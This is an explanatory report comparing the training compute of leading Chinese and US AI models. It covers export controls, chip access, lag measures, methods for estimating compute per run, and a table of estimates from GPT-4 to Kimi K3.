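# Training compute of leading Chinese AI models relative to the US frontier

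## What is being compared, and between whom

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computer chips perform to produce an AI model. It is a common measure for comparing the strongest Chinese and American models, and outsiders can often estimate it. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips that do most of this computation.

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI differ widely, often because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and the hardware behind them, reports that every model at the frontier of ability since 2023 came from the United States. It found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months, in data that include models from December 2025. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, puts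 the funding available to Chinese start-ups at a tenth of the American level. Both figures can be right, since Epoch AI compares the ability of models and Yap compares funding.

### What training compute buys

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Large training runs take more than 10²⁵ (a one followed by 25 zeros) of these operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, at 1,979 trillion operations a second on low-precision, 8-bit numbers. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would need about six days to perform 10²⁵ operations. In practice they would take longer, because no real run sustains the peak rate.

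Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that the model processes and produces. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions. Pre-training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Training compute here means the compute used in the final run, which produced the released model, and excludes earlier experiments.

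More training compute has tended to give better models because it allows more parameters and more training tokens. Experiments at OpenAI in 2020 and at DeepMind in 2022 found that a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Each further improvement of the same size takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so people usually compare training runs by the ratio of their compute rather than the difference. Prediction error is only loosely related to usefulness, and each curve applies to a particular way of training. A lab with better methods or data has higher compute efficiency, meaning it gets more capability from the same number of operations. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to save compute.

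Nearly all the leading Chinese models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small routing network sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". Compute per token therefore depends on the active parameters, those used for that token, so a model with a trillion parameters and 30 billion active ones takes about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 30 billion. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) lists this design among the ways Chinese labs get more out of limited compute.

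Headline sizes can therefore mislead. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, puts Kimi K3 in the three-trillion-parameter class. Readers can't estimate the model's training compute from that figure without also knowing the number of active parameters and training tokens.

### The developers

Two of the six main Chinese developers, Alibaba and ByteDance, are internet companies that can fund AI from their other businesses. Alibaba funds its Qwen models from e-commerce and cloud computing, and in August 2026 it was also planning to sell HK$80 billion of new shares, according to Huxiu. It can produce its own chips and has better access to data centres abroad than its competitor Tencent, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, funds its Seed models largely from advertising. Liu (2026), in *Which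 Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*, cites analysts who expect some of ByteDance's spending to reach smaller domestic chipmakers, particularly Iluvatar CoreX. Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, judge that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek all rely mainly on Nvidia for now.

The other four are start-ups. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Huxiu reports that by August 2026 it had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in its first outside funding round and was seeking the same amount again. *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models* (Chen, 2026) describes its interest in designing its own chips. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, raised about $7.5 billion in 2026. Its chips are harder to trace. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that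 the release of Kimi K3 drew US officials' attention to the Nvidia chips that Chinese firms legally rent overseas, which suggests that rented foreign capacity mattered to Moonshot. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It raised about 4 billion yuan by listing in Hong Kong and wants another 15 billion from a listing in mainland China. MiniMax, whose models carry the company's name, has also listed in Hong Kong. Z.ai and MiniMax both rent much of their compute from China's hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres, and Z.ai is building a data centre of its own.

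Epoch AI tracks five frontier developers in the US. OpenAI (the GPT models) and Anthropic (Claude) are funded by investors and sales, and rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents a mix of Nvidia chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, mainly from Amazon and Google. The other three, Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (Grok), get both money and chips from a parent company. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google's fleet consists largely of its own TPUs, and Meta has bought most of its computing power from Nvidia. SpaceXAI also trains on Nvidia chips.

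These statements are about companies, and it is often impossible to tell which chips trained a given model. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026, found that few developers publish which chips they used.

The leading Chinese and US AI companies differ in wealth as well as in chips. Huxiu puts the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at about $2 billion in August 2026, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as MiniMax and Z.ai together. The gap is narrower when larger Chinese companies are included, but Rhodium Group still expects 13 Chinese firms to invest only $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, while US data-centre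 investment comes to around $800 billion. Rhodium Group and Chan both treat the shortage of capital as a separate constraint from the shortage of chips. Any claim about the effect of export controls has to account for this, because a lab short of money would train smaller models even if it could buy any chip.

### The export controls and the chips

The export controls are US rules that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad set in October 2022 and tightened it a year later. Exporters need a licence for chips above certain technical thresholds, and the rules also bar Chinese firms from hiring leading manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC to make advanced AI chips. The licence requirement depends on the buyer as well as the destination, and in guidance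 of 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Chinese firms could long lawfully rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, but a rule in force since 19 November 2026 limits this. Advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

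Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, were the main chips cut off by the 2022 rules. Errors in those rules allowed Nvidia to sell slightly modified versions, the A800 and H800. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) credits these chips with enabling DeepSeek's rise. The H20 is a later chip for the Chinese market, better suited to running models than to training them.

The H200, an upgraded H100, dates from March 2024. It is a generation old, but in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters were built mainly on that generation, according to a count by IFP, a US think tank. Since January 2026 BIS has considered licences to sell such chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The B300 belongs to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.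 Analysts also use it as a unit to add up fleets of different chips. One B300 equivalent is the computing capacity of one B300 at 8-bit precision.

Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. In spring 2025, RAND estimated that it might take 300,000 Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 Nvidia B200s. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the best American chip is about five times as powerful as the best Chinese one.

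### Four measures of distance

Suppose the world has only two AI labs, Alder in the United States and Birch in China, and someone tests all their models on one scale of ability. (In practice that scale is often the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI fits statistically to the results of many benchmarks.) Alder has a million chips and Birch has 100,000 of the same kind (all figures in this example are invented).

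| Date of release | Alder (US) | Birch (China) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 120 points | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 115 points |
| July 2025 | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 130 points | no new model |
| January 2026 | 16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 140 points | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 130 points |

The compute ratio is the training compute of a US run divided by that of a Chinese run. It is four for the two models of January 2026, but two for Birch's newest model and Alder's model of July 2025, so a ratio means little unless the writer names both runs.

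The compute lag is the time between a US training run of a given size and the first Chinese run of that size. Alder used 4 × 10²⁵ operations in January 2025 and Birch did so in January 2026, so the compute lag is 12 months. The capability lag is the time between a US model reaching a given level of measured ability and the first Chinese model reaching it. Birch's newest model, from January 2026, scores 130 points, the same as Alder's July 2025 model, so the capability lag is six months. It is shorter than the compute lag because Birch matched Alder's July model with half the compute.

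Compute access covers all the chips a lab can use for research, training and serving users, whether it owns or rents them, at home or abroad. Alder leads by ten to one on this measure, a much larger gap than between the two newest runs. The gaps can differ because a lab with few chips can commit a large share of them to one important model, or train it for longer, which leaves less compute for experiments and customers. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

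A newspaper could correctly report that Birch has a quarter of the compute, is a year behind, is six months behind, or has a tenth of the chips, depending on what it compares.

Comparing real countries also requires choosing which models represent each side. The definitions above depend on the first Chinese model to reach a given level, so a single exceptional run can shorten the lag for the whole country. Epoch AI's study of Chinese compute trends instead compared groups of language models that had ranked among the ten largest on their side at the time. This gave 49 models from China and 60 from the rest of the world, not just the United States. Epoch AI also warned that its data may be less complete for Chinese models than for others. If the database missed a large Chinese run, the lag would look longer than it was.

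### Looking back and looking forward

Both lags can be measured backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. For Birch's training compute in January 2026, it is 12 months. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Birch's training compute has been doubling every year, and at that rate the two doublings from 4 × 10²⁵ to 16 × 10²⁵ operations will take 24 months.

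The two figures differ because the labs grow at different speeds. With steady growth, the backward-looking lag in years is the logarithm of the compute ratio divided by the logarithm of the leader's yearly growth factor. Alder's runs grow fourfold a year, so a ratio of four gives a lag of one year. The forward-looking lag divides by the logarithm of the follower's growth factor instead, so with a factor of two, the same ratio gives a lag of two years. The two lags also differ for capability. Birch gained 15 points in the past year and is 10 points short of Alder's newest model. At that pace it needs eight more months to match that model, while its backward-looking lag is six months.

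A backward-looking lag is calculated from past training runs, so it is only as reliable as the compute estimates for those runs. A forward-looking lag always requires a forecast of how fast the follower's training compute will grow, which for Chinese labs depends on chips they have not yet bought or rented.

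## How the compute of one training run is estimated

Every compute ratio and compute lag starts from an estimate of how many operations a single training run took. Labs seldom publish that number, but outsiders can estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips a lab used and how long it used them. When a lab publishes neither set of figures, outsiders have to guess, often from how well the model performs.

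### Counting operations

The usual formula for a language model, often shortened to 6ND, is:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from three calculations per token, each of which takes two operations per parameter. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction by multiplying numbers that represent the token by its parameters and adding up the results, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network from the error in that prediction, doing two more calculations of the same size at each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the algorithm can move on to the layer before. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that the algorithm can adjust them.

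Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, counts only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. It also counts every operation equally, whether it uses 8-, 16- or 32-bit numbers.

The formula leaves out any work that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The main omission is part of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. The compute this part needs per token grows with the length of the text, so it matters little for short passages but a great deal for very long ones. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, the company lengthened its training texts in stages from 4,000 tokens to a million, though it also designed forms of attention that need less compute for long texts. Some labs also recompute intermediate results to save memory, or repeat part of a run after a fault. The true number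 of operations is therefore usually somewhat higher than the formula gives.

### Counting chip time

The other method starts from the hardware:

compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain. They fall short of the peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%. In one of its worked examples, an early OpenAI image model took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. At a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Assuming 50% instead would raise the estimate by two-thirds, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details.

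Utilization may be lower at Chinese labs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 15–35% for pre-training at MiniMax and Z.ai. It assumes that the companies trained on H800s, which match the H100's peak speed but have worse memory and slower connections between chips.

### DeepSeek-V3 worked both ways

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to try both methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days.

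Counting operations gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The hardware method starts from 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. The H800's peak on 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion operations a second. At 30–50% utilisation, the run would have taken between 2.8 × 10²⁴ and 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a range that includes the first estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴. Dividing that estimate by the chip-seconds gives about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak.

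The speed per chip implied by the compute estimate is ordinary for a well-run cluster, which makes the estimate credible. If the run had taken three times as many operations in the same hours, each chip would have had to exceed its 16-bit peak. If it had taken a tenth as many, the chips would have been idle nearly all the time, which would be strange for a company that put so much engineering into keeping them busy.

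This check is weak for two reasons. First, DeepSeek did most of its multiplications on 8-bit numbers, for which peak throughput is about twice as high, so the true utilisation was nearer 17% and a larger error could have gone unnoticed. Second, the total of 2.664 million hours is exactly what DeepSeek's rate of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens gives for 14.8 trillion tokens, so the company may have calculated the total from that rate. If so, the number of tokens cancels out, and the check supports only the estimate of compute per token.

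Anyone can confirm the parameter count, because DeepSeek released the model. The token count is known only from the company's own report, but it isn't surprising for a model of this size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens. From that it estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with a reported total of 2.8 million. The rule comes from models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, so the close match may be partly luck.

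The reported total includes two smaller stages: 119,000 hours to train the model on longer texts and 5,000 hours of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. If these stages ran at the same speed, they would bring the run to 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek left earlier research and test runs out of the total.

### When a lab discloses little

For most closed models, outsiders don't know the parameter count or the number of training tokens, and often don't know the training hardware either. In these cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. In its study of Chinese compute trends, Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 models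 this way, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Including them did not noticeably change the overall result.

Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, hiding the known values and then estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ known |
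|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

The method can't distinguish the effect of more compute from that of good data and clever training. The estimates for all three Chinese models in the table were too high, as they would be if their developers got more from each operation than the developers of the reference models did, though three models are too few to prove it. The same error would inflate the estimate for a US lab with unusually good methods, making the US lead in compute look larger than it is. Imputed figures also can't be used to compare compute efficiency, because the method assumes that efficiency is similar across models. Epoch AI advises leaving these figures out of any analysis of how benchmarks relate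 to compute.

It also doesn't impute compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models use extra compute when they answer, so the earlier relationship between scores and training compute may not hold for them. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so imputation is of little use at the current frontier.

When direct evidence is unavailable, estimates rely on indirect evidence. For GPT-4, Epoch AI used second-hand reports of the chips and the length of training. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations from Anthropic's remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Sometimes the only evidence is the model's ability and the amount of hardware its developer is known to have.

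Epoch AI's database marks these differences with three labels, each of which stands for a 90% confidence interval:

| Label | True value probably lies between | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a third of the estimate and three times it | The developer reports the details, or only the utilisation is missing |
| Likely | a tenth of the estimate and ten times it | An important detail is ambiguous, such as the precision of the numbers |
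| Speculative | 1/31 of the estimate and 31 times it | Both the chips and the training time are guesses within a plausible range |

The label describes whichever of a model's recorded parameters, data and compute is least certain, so the compute may be better known than the label suggests.

Compute estimates tend to be more precise for Chinese models than for US ones. Most leading Chinese labs release their models, which reveals the number of parameters, and many also publish the number of training tokens. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and graded each estimate by its precision. Three of the four Chinese models received the highest grade, based on their parameters and tokens, but no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did. Meta was an exception among the large US developers because it had published the details of its Llama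 models.

Most of the uncertainty in a compute ratio therefore comes from the US estimate. Suppose a US run appears to have used ten times the compute of a Chinese one, with the US figure rated "likely" and the Chinese one "confident". If the two errors are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.8 to 130. Estimation errors matter less for the compute lag. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest language models outside China grew 4.8-fold a year, and at that pace a threefold error in one estimate changes the lag by about eight months.

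### Reinforcement learning

The 6ND formula works for pre-training, but in reinforcement learning the model also generates the answers it trains on. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, and training on it takes the usual six. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore uses eight operations per parameter for each generated token. The method in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) comes to ten because it includes another forward pass through a reference copy of the model, which is used to keep the new version from drifting too far from the copy.

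Generating answers that are later discarded can take more compute than any of this. According to *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a model that needs 20 attempts to produce one correct answer uses 40 operations per parameter per token to generate the attempts and six to train on the one that is kept.

Outsiders rarely know how many tokens a model generated during reinforcement learning. Chip-hours are a poor substitute, because chips run far below their peak speed while generating tokens. Denain and Wu give the utilisation for reinforcement learning as 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. If a lab's reinforcement learning takes a tenth as many operations as pre-training, but runs at 5% utilisation instead of 25%, it will take half as many chip-hours. The lab could truthfully say that its reinforcement learning was either a tenth or half the size of its pre-training.

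Post-training compute has grown quickly, however it is counted. In 2024, DeepSeek-V3's post-training, including reinforcement learning, took 0.2% as many chip-hours as its pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that before reasoning models, post-training usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. It cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months after reasoning models arrived. At that pace, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, but Epoch AI doubted that such growth could last much more than a year.

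*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published a year after V3, reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. This figure comes from the developer, but it is only a lower bound and covers more than reinforcement learning. If "cost" refers to chip time, the share of operations could be well below a tenth. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model, likewise reports that pre-training still took most of the chip-hours. Post-training took about nine days, and the team ran each stage several times with different settings. A strict count of the final run would include only the attempts that led to the released model.

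The highest figure is for Composer 2.5, a programming model that the US company Cursor built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the model's total compute went into Cursor's own post-training and reinforcement learning. If that total includes Moonshot's work, Cursor used five to six times as much compute on the model as Moonshot had. A single newsletter is weak evidence, and a specialised programming model may not be typical.

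On this evidence, post-training compute could therefore be anywhere from less than a tenth of pre-training compute to several times as much. Counting only pre-training still gives a fair estimate for DeepSeek-V3, but it may miss most of the compute used to train some 2026 models. It may also understate the US lead. DeepSeek's own paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* names insufficient post-training compute as one reason why open models, many of them Chinese, trail closed ones on hard tasks.

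### Data made by other models

Labs increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Generating this text takes little compute. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7 × 10²² operations to produce a trillion tokens, or 2% of what DeepSeek-V3 took to pre-train. It is less clear whether an estimate should also include the compute used to train the model that wrote the text, a question Epoch AI raises but does not settle.

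Whether an estimate includes the training of teacher models matters particularly for DeepSeek. Its researchers gave V3 some of its reasoning ability by training it on the outputs of a model from their R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training don't include that model's training. For V3.2, they first trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, each with large amounts of reinforcement learning, and used them to write data for the final model. *DeepSeek-V4* describes distilling more than ten teacher models into one student, in place of the last stage of reinforcement learning. The larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, so its pre-training compute is easy to estimate, at about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. But counting only the student's training leaves out nearly all the reinforcement learning that made the model good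 at reasoning.

Including the teachers' training compute makes sense when the teachers exist only to produce the final model, as DeepSeek's specialists do. It makes less sense when a teacher is a product in its own right, because its training would be counted again for every model that learned from it.

### New versions of old models

Many new models are older models trained further. DeepSeek made V3.2 by training V3.1-Terminus, a descendant of V3, on another 944 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that took about 2.1 × 10²³ operations. Including V3's original pre-training brings the total to at least 3.5 × 10²⁴, about 17 times as much, excluding post-training.

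Epoch AI includes the compute of the base model in a model's total. This is better for comparing what two models took to make, since V3.2 could not exist without V3. But adding up a lab's spending over a year this way would count a shared base model more than once, so Denain and Wu counted each base model only once. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement had come from post-training alone. Leaving out the base model would make each of those models seem to have taken far less compute than it did.

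A base model can also come from another country. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush explains that Cursor took Kimi K2.5, continued its pre-training with an emphasis on code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the next version started from the same Chinese model. Under Epoch AI's rule, the training compute of both American products includes the compute Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5.

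## Training compute of the leading Chinese and US models

By mid-2026, the largest Chinese training runs with a usable estimate had taken roughly 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest US runs had probably taken 20 to 100 times as many.

The table below lists training runs from both countries. Most figures come from the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and US models and carry its confidence labels, which range from "confident" (within a factor of three) to "speculative" (within a factor of 31). The figures for GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Doubao-pro come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ operations, in which Epoch AI grades estimates by precision instead. The figures for the 2026 Chinese models come from applying the 6ND formula to known parameter counts and cover only pre-training. Dates are release dates, except for DeepSeek-V4, where the date is that of its technical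 report.

| Date | Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence or basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | US | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | China | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 (SpaceXAI) | US | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | US | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
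| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | US | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | China | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | US | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| By mid-2025 | Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | China | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | High precision |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (SpaceXAI) | US | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| August 2025 | GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | China | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
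| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | US | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | China | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | China | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | China | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | Reported parameters and tokens |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Reported parameters and tokens |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | China | 1.25–2.5 × 10²⁵ | Reported parameters, assumed tokens |
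| 2026 | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | US | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | An outsider's guess from hardware |

### The Chinese runs

The best-known Chinese models of 2025 were trained with similar amounts of compute. The estimates for DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Alibaba's main open model, from DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, are all between 3.4 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

Some of these models share a base. R1 is V3 with further training, so Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the two as one. K2 Thinking is likewise Kimi K2 with further training. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's higher figure for K2 Thinking presumably includes the later training. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training the K2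 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens, which brings the total to about 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Other Chinese companies had already trained models with more compute than DeepSeek-V3. ByteDance's Doubao-pro, from the model family behind its Doubao chatbot, took an estimated 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, seven times as many as DeepSeek-V3. This is one of the firmer estimates because it is based on parameter and token counts. Epoch AI estimates, on the same basis, that an early version of Z.ai's GLM-4 took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and Huawei's Pangu Ultra took 1.1 × 10²⁵. Using DeepSeek-V3 to represent all of Chinese AI therefore overstates the US lead in compute several times over.

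The highest Chinese figure on Epoch AI's list is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus. It is less reliable because Epoch AI imputed it from benchmark scores, a method that overestimated the compute of every Chinese model in its published tests. Z.ai's later GLM-4.5 used about an eighth as much compute. However, the firmer estimate for GLM-4 suggests that Z.ai had made larger runs before GLM-4.5, so the true figure for GLM-4-Plus may lie between GLM-4.5's and the imputed one.

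Qwen3-Max is also uncertain. Epoch AI describes it as a model of about a trillion parameters and labels its compute estimate speculative.

DeepSeek and Moonshot both increased their training compute in 2026. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took nearly three times as many operations as training V3. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

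Kimi K3's training compute is harder to estimate because none of the three sources cited here gives the number of training tokens. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the longer report that followed, and Diogenes's research notes on the same report, *Kimi K3*, both give more exact figures of 2.78 trillion total parameters and 104.2 billion active parameters.

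If K3 was trained on 20 to 40 trillion tokens, its training took between 1.25 × 10²⁵ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Other recent Chinese models were trained on similar amounts of data. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens and K2.5 on about 30 trillion in all. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, implies about 36 trillion.

But K3 has more than twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro, and larger models usually need more data. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), a forum post that estimates model sizes from hardware, gives 240 tokens per active parameter as the best ratio for a model that uses about 1/30 of its parameters at a time. K3 uses about 1/27. At that ratio, K3 would have needed 25 trillion tokens and 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. But Moonshot trained K2 on about 480 tokens per active parameter. If Moonshot did the same for K3,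 it used 50 trillion tokens and 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the range in the table.

Even the lowest of these figures is higher than V4-Pro's. Moonshot intended the increase, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. In its own report, Moonshot argues that pre-training had to catch up because developers of open models had worked mainly on reinforcement learning and on how models use compute after release, while most models stayed near a trillion parameters. The estimate leaves out nine teacher models, which Moonshot trained with reinforcement learning and then distilled into K3.

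It is unclear whether K3 is the largest Chinese training run. Its range overlaps with the estimate for Doubao-pro, and the table has no 2026 models from ByteDance, Alibaba or Z.ai, which has since released GLM-5.2.

### The US runs

Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁶ on the mid-2025 list and is 3.5 × 10²⁶ in the later data. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known training run. Some US models without an estimate may well have taken more.

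The table puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations and GPT-5 slightly higher, but Epoch AI argued in 2025 that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5. The table's figure for GPT-4.5 predates that argument and comes from benchmark scores, so it is probably too low. Nesov puts GPT-4.5 at about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, the amount 100,000 H100s could perform in three months.

Nesov and Epoch AI also disagree about GPT-4o's training compute. Nesov estimates about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, while Epoch AI imputes 3.8 × 10²⁵, about a fifth as many. Nesov thinks OpenAI reused GPT-4o's base model for GPT-5.1. Since OpenAI may have built the whole GPT-5 series on that base model, the estimate for GPT-5 could be wrong by a similar factor.

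Epoch AI had no direct evidence of Claude Opus 4's training compute, so it extrapolated from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Because Opus 4 is a larger model from a later generation, Epoch AI estimated that it took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's later data list the compute of Opus 4 as unknown.

The evidence for US models released in 2026 is weaker still. Nesov's estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations is for the largest models of the year, "probably Mythos 5" and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It assumes that the developer trained on 200,000 H100s, or on Amazon chips of equal capacity, for three months. With each chip at 40% of an 8-bit peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, that works out as:

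200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷

The number of chips is itself a guess. Nesov starts from the one to two gigawatts of computing capacity that a leading lab had at the end of 2025, and assumes that 300 megawatts went to the largest run. *My picture of the present in AI*, another forum discussion, also gives a figure of about 10²⁷, but that figure relies on similar guesses about hardware and may not be independent of Nesov's.

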